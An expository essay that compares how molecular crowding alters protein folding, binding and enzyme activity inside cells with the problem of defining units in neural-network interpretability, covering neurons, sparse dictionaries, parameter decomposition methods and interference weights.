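Danielsson, Mu and colleagues (2015) measured protein folding inside living cells in *Thermodynamics of protein destabilization in live cells*. They used a shortened version of SOD1, a human protein whose mutations cause an inherited form of the nerve disease ALS. A further mutation in its core weakened it enough that both folded and unfolded copies were present at body temperature. They labelled the protein with nitrogen-15 and used electric pulses to get it into human ovarian cancer cells. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which distinguishes atoms by their magnetic surroundings, let them compare the amounts of folded and unfolded protein without breaking the cells open. They made the same comparison in *E. coli* that produced the protein themselves, and in test tubes with various crowders.

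The shares below are calculated from the reported free energies at 37 °C. The crowder figures are for 100 grams per litre, and the one for lysozyme is extrapolated from lower concentrations.

| Surroundings | Share of protein folded |
|---|---|
| Dilute buffer | 44% |
| Ficoll | 56% |
| PEG | 54% |
| Bovine serum albumin | 41% |
| Lysozyme | 10% |
| *E. coli* cells | 29% |
| Human cancer cells | 15% |

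Ficoll and PEG stabilised the folded protein, as excluded volume predicts, but both kinds of cell destabilised it. In the human cells, the ratio of unfolded to folded protein was about four times that in buffer, whereas the mutations that cause inherited ALS shift the same kind of balance by less than a factor of three. Danielsson and colleagues attribute the cells' effect to brief attractions that favour the unfolded form.

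The lysozyme result supports this explanation. Lysozyme carries a strong positive charge and the SOD1 fragment a slight negative one, so electrical attraction may be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it. When used as crowders, a negatively charged intact form of SOD1 slightly stabilised the fragment, while albumin, which is more negatively charged, slightly destabilised it.

The difference between the two kinds of cell also depended on temperature, so no fixed correction could capture it. At 37 °C the protein was more stable in *E. coli* than in the human cells, but at low temperatures it was less stable. Proteins can unfold in the cold as well as in heat, and in *E. coli* the temperature at which cold had unfolded half of this protein rose from about −2 °C to 8 °C.

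The fourfold shift has a large effect because the protein was already close to evenly split between folded and unfolded. Without the weakening mutation, only about 0.07% of it would be unfolded in buffer at 37 °C. If the cells raised the ratio of unfolded to folded protein by the same factor, more than 99.6% would still be folded. An experimenter who measured only how much of the protein was folded would probably miss the change.

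Other proteins become more stable inside cells. Danielsson and colleagues list several, including phosphoglycerate kinase, an enzyme that helps break down sugar. Its stability also varied with cell type and the stage of the cell's division cycle. *Polyanions Cause Protein Destabilization Similar to That in Live Cells* (Sörensen, Leeb and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes stability as rising for some proteins and falling for others, depending on the protein's sequence and the host cell. Harada, Tochio and colleagues used simulations and experiments to trace the loss of stability in a small protein called villin to contact with the proteins crowding it (*Reduced Native State Stability in Crowded Cellular Environment Due to Protein-Protein Interactions*, 2013).

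In *Molecular crowding effects on protein stability in a bacterial proteome*, McKeever, Dillon and colleagues (2026) ran a broader survey of 484 proteins from the bacterium *Cupriavidus necator*. They broke the cells open, added one of six synthetic crowders at 150 grams per litre, and heated samples to ten temperatures between 30 and 70 °C. They then used mass spectrometry to measure how much of each protein was still dissolved. Most proteins responded little, and the average melting temperature fell, contrary to the excluded-volume prediction. Crowding significantly stabilised proteins in 30 cases and destabilised them in 39.

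That count is weak evidence of how many proteins crowding affects. The cutoff would select about 5% of values on any bell curve, and each crowder had only one full run. The fall in melting temperature is also hard to interpret, because the method detects proteins clumping and dropping out of solution. Excluded volume encourages clumping, so it could lower the measured temperature even while it stabilises the folded form.

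### Binding in polymer solutions and in cells

Phillip, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Common crowding agents have only a small effect on protein-protein interactions*, tested the prediction that crowding tightens binding. They measured binding between TEM1, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin-like antibiotics, and its inhibitor BLIP, and between the enzyme barnase and its inhibitor barstar. In solutions of PEG or dextran, association and dissociation slowed slightly and to a similar degree. Since Kd = koff/kon, the two changes nearly cancelled and the affinity stayed close to its value in water. A third, weakly binding pair clumped together in PEG instead of pairing more tightly.

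Three years later, Phillip, Kiss and Schreiber (2012), in *Protein-binding dynamics imaged in a living cell*, measured how fast the proteins TEM1 and BLIP bind inside HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells. They started the reaction by injecting protein through a fine needle and followed it with fluorescent labels that exchange energy when close together. The association rate was 25% below the test-tube value for the normal pair, 50% below it for a mutant whose charges had been adjusted to speed up binding, and unchanged for a slow-binding mutant. Differences in density between cells altered the rates by up to a factor of two. They concluded that researchers could reasonably apply test-tube results for this interaction to cells.

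However, they measured only how fast the proteins came together in cells, and another experiment found a large change in how fast a complex fell apart.

Davis and Gruebele, in *Cellular sticking can strongly reduce complex binding by speeding dissociation*, studied U1A, a protein that helps cells edit their RNA, and a short piece of RNA it binds. They injected both into human bone cancer cells, warmed the cells by about 3 °C at a time with a laser, and watched the complex partly dissociate after each jump. The Kd was 70 nM in dilute solution, about 3,000 nM in the cytoplasm and 4,400 nM in the nucleus. With 1,000 nM of free RNA, about 93% of the protein would be bound in the test tube but only 25% in the cytoplasm. The association rate hardly changed, so faster dissociation caused almost all of the loss of binding.

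Davis and Gruebele then tried to reproduce the effect in a test tube. PEG at 150 grams per litre made binding tighter, as expected from excluded volume. Salt weakened binding, but matching the cells would have required more than twice the normal concentration. The contents of broken cells, even when diluted, came closest to reproducing the effect. They therefore attribute it to "sticking", meaning weak attachments to many other molecules in the cell. In their model, U1A and the RNA can still meet and bind while stuck to other molecules, but the complex is less stable.

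The model fits the data, although other combinations of rates might fit as well. It also helps explain the contrast with TEM1 and BLIP, because U1A and RNA are both highly charged and so more likely to stick to other molecules. Davis and Gruebele point out that a molecule that binds one partner strongly can still have trouble avoiding the combined effect of many weak interactions. Superposition may be a counterpart of this effect in neural networks.

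The labelled U1A was a weakened form of the natural protein, which has a Kd of 0.08 nM. If the cell weakened the natural protein's binding by the same factor, the Kd would rise to between 3 and 5 nM, still low enough to keep most of the protein bound in 1,000 nM of free RNA. A very strong test-tube affinity may therefore be necessary, because sticking and competition for the binding site reduce it in the cell.

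### Enzymes among crowders

Excluded volume should have little effect on how an enzyme binds a small substrate. The enzyme is nearly the same size with or without the substrate bound, so the activity coefficients (γ) of the enzyme and the complex largely cancel.

Vöpel and Makhatadze measured three enzymes with and without 200 grams of Ficoll per litre, and found only small changes in KM. For acylphosphatase, KM went from 100 to 80 µM, which is within experimental error. For phosphoglycerate kinase, it rose from 340 to 430 µM with one substrate and fell from 3,300 to 2,000 µM with another. They also collected published values for nine other enzymes. Crowders lowered KM in eight, by factors of 1.3 to 3.3, and raised it about tenfold in the ninth, a copper-containing enzyme. They summarise this list as "not significantly affected", which is too strong for the copper-containing enzyme.

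It is also too strong for one of their own results. The kcat of acylphosphatase fell from 1,100 to 300 per second in Ficoll, a nearly fourfold drop, about as large as the typical difference between test-tube and cell rates in *E. coli*. A third enzyme, GAPDH, slowed by about a quarter, and here excluded volume probably did act as the theory predicts. Ficoll promotes the assembly of single GAPDH molecules into groups of four, which Vöpel and Makhatadze report are about 30 times less active.

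The choice of polymer can reverse crowding's effect on catalysis, as it can for stability. Ostrowska and colleagues had found that PEG reduced the turnover of a protein-cutting enzyme from the hepatitis C virus, while Ficoll increased it. They simulated the enzyme atom by atom to find out why. In the simulations, both polymers touched the enzyme and slowed its movement, but PEG slowed the substrate much more than Ficoll did, and Ficoll increased substrate binding near the active site more. They conclude that no polymer is completely inert.

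Some enzymes also have to change shape as they work. *Allosteric regulation of enzymatic catalysis by molecular crowding* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated one of these, adenylate kinase, which moves a phosphate group from ATP to the related molecule AMP. Two flaps on the enzyme close over the substrates and must reopen to release the products. The simulation represented each amino acid as one bead and followed the complete cycle, with spherical crowders filling 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the volume. In the main runs, the crowders were not attracted to the enzyme.

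Crowding favoured the closed shape, which is more compact. When crowders filled 30% of the volume, they roughly halved the activity of the normal enzyme, which is closed about 30% of the time when empty. But crowding sped up an artificial variant, simulated by Ren and colleagues, that is closed only 0.3% of the time. Variants between these two sped up with a few crowders and slowed down with many.

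These results depend on which step takes longest. Suppose an enzyme takes 2 milliseconds to close over its substrates and 10 to release the products, for a cycle of 12. If crowding halves the closing time and doubles the release time, the cycle grows to 21 milliseconds. If closing instead takes 10 milliseconds and release takes 2, the same changes shorten the cycle to 9.

Adding weak attraction made the normal enzyme slightly faster than it was among inert crowders, but stronger attraction nearly stopped it at high crowding. In a variant that strongly prefers the closed shape, strong attraction raised activity above its level in dilute solution.

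Ren and colleagues modeled the crowders as identical spheres and assumed that substrates move as fast among them as in water. They also warn that the mechanism may not apply to enzymes that hardly change shape. Their result for the normal enzyme needs an experimental test, especially because Ostrowska and colleagues cite measurements in which PEG, dextran and Ficoll all increased the activity of AK3L1, another adenylate kinase. These measurements could still fit the simulation if AK3L1 is open most of the time, which researchers would have to measure separately.

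### Why no single factor corrects for "the cell"

Excluded volume correctly predicts the direction of several test-tube results: Ficoll stabilised the SOD1 fragment, PEG made U1A bind RNA more tightly, and GAPDH forms groups more readily among crowders. It does not fully explain the Ficoll result, because Danielsson and colleagues found that most of the stabilisation came from a change in enthalpy, or heat content, whereas excluded volume by itself works through the number of arrangements open to the crowders. Inside cells, excluded volume fails to predict the best-measured results. It predicts that cells should stabilise the SOD1 fragment and tighten U1A binding, but they destabilised the fragment and weakened the binding.

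The equation for K_app survives these failures because it allows each γ to include attraction as well as repulsion. That flexibility is also its weakness. A researcher who does not know the soft term can choose one afterwards to fit almost any result. To make a prediction, they would need to know it beforehand. Hoppe and Minton describe ways to infer activity coefficients from osmotic pressure or scattered light, which work well for a solution of one protein. For a cell, the first approximation to each coefficient is already a sum over every other component:

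ln γi = Σ Bij cj

Here cj is the concentration of component j, and Bij describes how that component interacts with molecule i. A cell contains thousands of components, and the sum differs for A, B and the complex AB. It also changes with temperature and the cell's composition.

No single multiplier converts test-tube values to values in the cell, because the factor is close to 1 for TEM1's association with BLIP and about 1/40 for U1A's affinity for its RNA in the cytoplasm. Multiplying U1A's test-tube affinity by the hard-sphere estimate of 8.8 would give a worse prediction than leaving it unchanged.

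Judging by the experiments, crowding is likely to matter most for proteins that are only just stable, for highly charged molecules such as RNA and the proteins that bind it, and for enzymes whose rate is limited by a large change of shape. A stable protein will usually stay folded, and an enzyme with a small substrate will often keep a similar KM. For pairs such as TEM1 and BLIP, the association rate measured in a test tube is a reasonable first guess for the rate in the cell, but the dissociation rate has to be measured separately in the cell.

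## Are the parts of a network as well defined as a purified enzyme?

U1A bound RNA about fortyfold more weakly in a cell than in a test tube, and the two measurements can be compared because both were of the same protein. A gene specifies the order of the protein's amino acids, and strong chemical bonds hold them together in one chain. The chain's contacts with neighbouring molecules are mostly much weaker, so the protein usually stays intact during purification. A neural network has no such clear boundaries between its parts. Each weight matrix is a single block of numbers, and researchers have to decide where one part ends and the next begins.

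Enzymes are not perfectly well defined. One gene can produce several versions of an enzyme, called isoforms, and separate genes can produce enzymes that catalyse the same reaction. Some enzymes change their activity when they join a partner. Others have a second function. For example, one form of aconitase is an enzyme while it holds a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms, but binds messenger RNA and acts as a regulator once it has lost the cluster. These complications make it hard to say what a protein chain does, but biochemists usually know which chain they are studying because they can read its sequence. Interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on an equivalent of the chain in neural networks.

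### Neurons and attention heads

A network is built from parts such as neurons and attention heads, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that these are not the natural units of its computation. One problem is that a single neuron can take part in unrelated computations, as did the InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and cars. Heads also have the opposite problem, because one computation can be spread over several of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that several heads in the same layer of a small language model shared the work of attending to the previous token.

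Recent results suggest that neurons are better units of analysis than their reputation implies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested neurons on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They kept only the neurons with the largest estimated effect and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about the same number of units with sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct the activations at one point in the network instead of a layer's output.

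Part of the improvement came from measuring neurons before the MLP layer mixes their contributions. Earlier comparisons used the layer's output, and circuits built from it needed about a hundred times as many units. Arora and colleagues suspect that individual neurons work better because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

Subject–verb agreement is one hand-picked task. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead ran the same model on ten million varied prompts, looked for neurons that were repeatedly important together, and tested the resulting groups on new prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the group's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two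 sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers kept those six, plus four others that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, so the group seems a better candidate for a part than the single neuron. But even when a group could include up to 128 neurons, such groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to their search method and partly to computations that may not be confined to a few neurons.

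### Features that split

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are meant to solve the cat-and-car problem by finding features, units that each stand for one property. However, the researcher chooses how many features the dictionary (the full set) can hold, and the features change with that choice. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks, which in a larger dictionary may break up into separate features for question marks, full stops and commas, an effect called feature splitting. The same paper cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the features in the larger one are new. The others represent much the same concepts as before, but with fewer features active at a time.

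Splitting happens because training rewards a dictionary for rebuilding the activations accurately with few active features. Suppose a network represents a question mark as the sum of a "punctuation" direction and a "question mark" direction. A dictionary that matched the network would use two features on that token, but one with a spare unit can store the sum as a single feature and rebuild exactly the same vector with one active feature. If it does this for every punctuation mark, it has no feature for punctuation in general, even if the network uses one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that methods of this kind inevitably split hierarchies. If so, a dictionary can lack a general feature without this being evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

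Sometimes the general feature remains but misses some cases. For example, the punctuation feature might not activate on question marks because a specialised feature already covers them. This is called absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise as the dictionary gets wider and sparser. Making the dictionary narrower doesn't solve the problem, because features then start to merge.

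*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's true features. It compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that some features in the larger ones combined several features from the smaller ones. So a larger dictionary does not simply give a finer view of the same parts. Better instruments also help biochemists find more enzymes, but the enzymes they had already identified remain valid units.

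### Pieces of a weight matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, divide up the weights instead of the activations. Their method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of parameter subcomponents, which are pieces of the simplest possible kind:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix formed from a reading vector v and a writing vector u. The piece takes the dot product of v with the incoming activations and multiplies u by the result. If v is (1, 2), u is (3, 1) and the incoming activations are (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and the piece outputs (12, 4). The last term, Δ, is whatever the pieces don't capture, and training pushes it towards zero. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap, as mechanisms in superposition would.

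Requiring the pieces to sum to the original matrix barely narrows the choice, because any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. VPD narrows it further by training the pieces on text. A second neural network takes the model's activations as input and scores how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. The score sets how far the piece can be shrunk while the model's predictions hardly change. A piece with a score of 0.4 should be able to shrink to any size down to 40% of the original, while one with a score of 0 can be removed entirely and one with a score of 1 has to stay as it is. Training penalises high scores, which favours pieces of which only a few are necessary at a time.

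To check the scores, the training procedure shrinks the pieces within their permitted limits, runs the model, and measures how far its predictions diverge from the original ones. It can't try every combination, because roughly 9,800 pieces are unnecessary at a typical token, and there are more than 10^2,900 ways to choose which of them to remove, even without counting partial shrinking. VPD therefore draws some combinations at random and searches for others that change the predictions as much as possible. This search makes the method adversarial.

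Another penalty discourages combining unrelated mechanisms in one piece. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms write along the same vector u but read along different vectors, v₁ and v₂. Their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is rank-one, so the method could store both as a single piece. The penalty rises slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is necessary, so two rarely used pieces incur a smaller total penalty than one that is used twice as often.

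VPD had two predecessors. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component was a set of weights as large as the model itself, which would take far too much memory for a big network. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the rank-one pieces and the random removals. Researchers developed both methods mainly on toy models whose mechanisms they knew in advance. VPD added the search for damaging combinations and the penalty on frequent use.

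### Removal in any combination

A simpler test would remove all the unnecessary pieces at once and check that the model's predictions stay the same. In the web version of the paper, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) show how this test could be passed by a deliberately useless decomposition. It has one piece for each text in the training data, and that piece makes the model give the right output on that text when all the other pieces are removed. Each piece is scored 1 on its own text and 0 on all others. This decomposition would pass the test perfectly, but it is a giant lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works.

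It fails when some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces stay on, because they interfere with the output. Splitting one piece into ten near-copies and marking only one as necessary fails for the same reason, since leaving all ten on would make the output about ten times too large. The stricter check also detects pieces that cancel. Suppose one piece raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the score by 3, so VPD has to count both as necessary.

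If a decomposition passes, explanations of single texts can be combined into an explanation of many. Suppose one set of pieces explains the model's output on text A and another set explains its output on text B. The two sets together should give the right output on both texts, because the output on A is right with or without the pieces needed only for B, and the same holds in reverse.

In biochemical terms, this tests whether the parts work independently of context, although the comparison is an inference that Bushnaq and colleagues do not make. On a given text, the necessary pieces correspond to the reacting molecules and the unnecessary ones to the crowders around them. The necessary pieces must produce the same result whatever mixture of the others is present. U1A and its RNA would fail this test, because molecules that took no part in the reaction weakened their binding. Under VPD's rule,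 those crowders would count as necessary parts.

The test varies only the pieces with low scores and does not show how the necessary pieces depend on each other. The scores are also set separately for each token, so a piece can pass the test in every text but play different roles in different ones.

VPD's own pieces pass only in part. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the divergence from the original model is 0.83, but after 320 steps it is 40.2, far above the 4.99 that came from removing the "an" neurons in the larger model. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable and perhaps harmless. If 9,800 unnecessary pieces each push a token's score up or down by 0.001 at random, the pushes mostly cancel when all the pieces are present, leaving a shift of around 0.1. A search that removes only the downward ones produces a shift of about 4.9, even though no single piece matters.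 Braun and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals researchers are likely to make.

### How many pieces, and do two runs agree?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained, which has 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces across its 24 weight matrices. After training the decomposition, 9,972 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 of them, about 2%, were necessary at each token position.

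They then repeated the decomposition with room for half, twice and four times as many pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. (This is lower than 9,972 because they used a different threshold for "in use".) By contrast, the number of active features in the transcoders they trained for comparison grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. VPD leaves most of its spare room empty, which is the best evidence that its pieces reflect something in the model.

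A second comparison is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 57.0% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large, as would happen if features split. For VPD the figure was 2.7%. But this measure also counts a piece with no close match as unsplit, and VPD's pieces match poorly from one run to the next. The table gives the average similarity between each vector and its best match in a second run of the same method from a different random start. A 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

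| Method | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing vectors | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| VPD before any training | 0.13 |

The comparison with a purified enzyme is weakest here. Two laboratories that purify the same enzyme from the same strain get the same sequence, while two runs of VPD on the same model get noticeably different pieces. The 0.81 for ordinary transcoders doesn't make them right, since a method can split features the same way every time. But it does mean that VPD has settled how many pieces there are without settling which pieces they are.

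*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) lists several reasons why runs might differ, some of them harmless. A mechanism may be too complicated for one rank-one piece. If it needs two, many different pairs have the same sum, and only the sum is meaningful. The query and key vectors in an attention layer can also rotate together without changing how well they match. Other differences are errors, such as those from a run that stopped before it had settled. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many sets of mechanisms that describe it equally well, rather than one true set.

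### Should researchers decompose activations or parameters?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues against starting from activations. It distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Suppose a layer's activations differ between British and American spelling, but no later layer uses the difference. A dictionary trained to reconstruct the activations may well give the difference a feature, because that improves the reconstruction. In the comments on the paper, one author agreed with a critic that this argument was not conclusive.

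Bushnaq and colleagues add that transcoders are wider than the original layers, so they can carry out computations those layers could not. A sum of weight pieces, by contrast, is always a possible setting of the original network's weights. Splitting weights into pieces also works for both attention and MLP layers.

The case for studying activations is that weights alone are ambiguous. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that a matrix has many possible decompositions, and that only the activations show which of them the model uses. Activations also matter in practice, because a researcher cannot judge whether a mechanism is dangerous without knowing what its inputs and outputs represent, and a description of the weights does not include that.

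The two sides already overlap, since VPD uses activations to score its pieces. Cao and colleagues learn both decompositions together in activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). Each weight piece is paired with one activation feature and is included only when that feature is active. ASPD trains the features to reconstruct the activations, and the included pieces to reconstruct the output of their own weight matrix. VPD, by contrast, gets most of its training signal from the model's final predictions, which in a deep model may be dozens of layers away from the matrix being decomposed.

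Cao and colleagues tested the methods on one matrix from each of three models. They showed a language model four examples of text on which a piece was active and one example from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
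| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

VPD did no better than guessing on the two larger models. Raising its threshold for counting a piece as active did not fix this, and adding ASPD's local training signal helped only a little. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in full, VPD's pieces had done about as well on a similar test as transcoders trained layer by layer. The method seems to work less well on larger models, or at least when applied to one matrix deep inside a large model.

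A high intruder score shows that a piece is active on texts with something in common, but not that the piece is one of the model's own parts. A narrow feature produced by splitting could score very well. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's penalties for failing when pieces are removed in any combination, found that their effects were mixed or harmful, and left them out. ASPD's training therefore has nothing in their place to prevent splitting. Its switches come from a sparse dictionary whose size the researchers choose, so its pieces may well multiply as the dictionary grows. This is more likely because the transcoder in the table is, in Cao and colleagues' mathematics, a special case of the same scheme.

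### Pieces that depend on the chosen text

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey adapted VPD to look only for the pieces needed on text that a researcher selects. Running ordinary VPD on the selected text alone works poorly, because the pieces then have to be right only for the activations that occur in that text and can do anything on others. Targeted decomposition therefore also trains on general text, with one large catch-all component for everything the selected text does not need. The catch-all stays switched on for general text, but an adversary can remove any share of it on the selected text, so the small pieces have to be sufficient there without it.

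On text in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, the method found 1,638 pieces in the same 67-million-parameter model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". This gave 77 pieces. When they ran the method on each line separately, 69 of the 77 had a close match in at least one of the two results, which is reassuring evidence that the method is consistent.

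But the full decomposition uses 1,708 pieces on the same two lines. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference mainly to merging. If two pieces are always active together and in the same proportion in the selected text, the targeted method can store them as one. The size of a part then depends on which texts the researcher included.

The method can also miss parts that have a backup. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough. The decomposition left many of the copying pieces in the catch-all, because the training rewards using as few pieces as possible. They saw preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS pieces. Biochemists face a similar difficulty when an isoform can do an enzyme's job, but they can find the isoform by looking for its gene.

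Merged pieces also have a counterpart in biochemistry. Someone who had only ever seen two protein chains bound together might take them for one, but a strong detergent would usually separate them, and sequencing would then show two chains. A researcher who suspects that a piece of a network has merged two functions can add texts that use one function without the other and run the decomposition again, but has no equivalent of a sequence to check the result against.

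## How far do connections read from weights hold on real inputs?

After dividing a network into features, researchers can calculate a virtual weight between any two of them, but many of these connections do nothing on real text. Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, removed 70% of the virtual weights in a very small model, and its predictions barely changed. A weight's size was a poor guide to whether they could remove it. In larger models, researchers have tested only selected connections, often under conditions that favour those connections.

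### Why superposition produces interference weights

A virtual weight is a dot product, so it is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular vectors. If a network stores more than 20 features in that space, some of their vectors must overlap, which creates nonzero virtual weights between features that may be unrelated.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose their vectors have length 1 and are 120° apart, so that the dot product of each vector is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. If only the first feature is active, with an activation of 1, the network reads back 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the result is correct despite the overlap. If the first two features are both active at 1, the network reads back 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for each,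 half the true value.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network of this kind with 100 features and 20 dimensions. It had to return every feature unchanged after squeezing them all through the smaller space:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of 100 feature values, W is the matrix that compresses them, and b is a list of constant offsets. W contains 2,000 numbers, but WᵀW contains 10,000 virtual weights. Only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are useful for this task. The other 9,900 would ideally be zero, but they can't all be. If every vector has a length of 1, the root-mean-square dot product between different vectors is at least 0.2. The network still works because each feature is active in only 2% of inputs, so on average only two are active at a time.

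Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In principle, researchers could use this difference to tell useful weights from interference. With a large language model, they would have to train the model twice and match the features of the two versions, which is hard when even two decompositions of the same model disagree.

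Interference weights were small in the first toy network, but Olah and colleagues had seen a real network in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, had useful and interference weights of similar size. They reproduced this by replacing the toy network's copying task with a more complicated one, in which 128 features in 16 dimensions had to influence each other according to a partly random pattern. The two kinds of weight then overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

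Interference weights can also be defined in more than one way. Under one definition, interference is the difference between a weight and the value it would have had if the network had enough dimensions. A weight of 0.8, for example, might consist of a useful 1.0 and an interference of −0.2. Under the other, a whole weight is interference if removing it doesn't make the network's predictions worse. Turner and colleagues use the second definition, which doesn't require them to know what the weights would be in a network with enough dimensions.

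Splitting a weight into useful and unwanted amounts assumes that the amounts sum to the weight. Olah and colleagues give a case where this fails, in which a network has to double two features that it stores as opposite directions along a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles both features, but adding a separate 2 for each would give 4. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a predecessor of VPD, also assumes that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate useful connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

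The toy model shows that a lack of dimensions is enough to produce interference weights, but not how many of these weights a language model has or how much they matter. Its authors call the work preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in all its claims.

### A one-layer language model written out in full

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP, then multiplied the matrices along every path through the network to get a virtual weight for each pair of endpoints.

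The total came to about 331 million. The model can handle 1,024 positions in a text, and each position also counts as an input, which brings the number of inputs to 5,120. The counts below follow from these sizes and the model's four attention heads. An output score is the number the model assigns to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
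|---|---|
| From the current token or position to an output score | 21 |
| From the current token or position to a feature | 21 |
| From a feature to an output score | 17 |
| From an attended token or position, through a head, to an output score | 84 |
| From an attended token or position, through a head, to a feature | 84 |
| Between two tokens or positions, setting how strongly a head attends | 105 |

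The expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, once a correction is added for the transcoder's errors. It has over a hundred times as many weights because connections that shared 256 dimensions now have separate entries.

In one example, the model correctly completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to the output scores, and none ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position favours "Mrs", the attention path favours "ely", and the MLP path favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that scores fairly well on all three.

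The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output score is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Tokens and output scores are part of the model's design, so a faulty transcoder cannot explain the connection. Turner and colleagues attribute it to superposition, since nothing in the training text would have made this weight large if training could have set each virtual weight separately.

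### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find more weights like this one, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much it improves the model's predictions on average.

Both are measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A language model's loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 1 nat, the probability of the correct token falls to 37% of its previous value, and a rise of 0.01 nats lowers it by about 1%. Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats. The trained model has a loss of 3.38 nats on unseen text, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 3.4% every time.

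The formula for effectiveness is

effectiveness = ½ × average over tokens of Var_p(a)

where a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the output scores, and Var_p is the variance of that list, with each entry weighted by the model's probability for that token. It uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight.

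For a weight w that leads straight to one output score, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the target token. Suppose a source token makes up one in every thousand tokens in the text, and s is 1 whenever it appears. A weight of 0.5 to a target with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.00002 nats. A weight of 1 from the same source to a target with a probability of one in 100,000 has an effectiveness of 0.000000005. The second weight is twice as large but 4,000 times less effective, because it promotes a token that remains very unlikely.

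Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed. In the same example, removing the weight of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.42 nats when the target token is correct and lowers it by 0.08 nats when another token is correct, so the weight helps on average only if the target follows the source more than about 16% of the time. A positive weight to a token that never follows the source, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", can only raise the loss.

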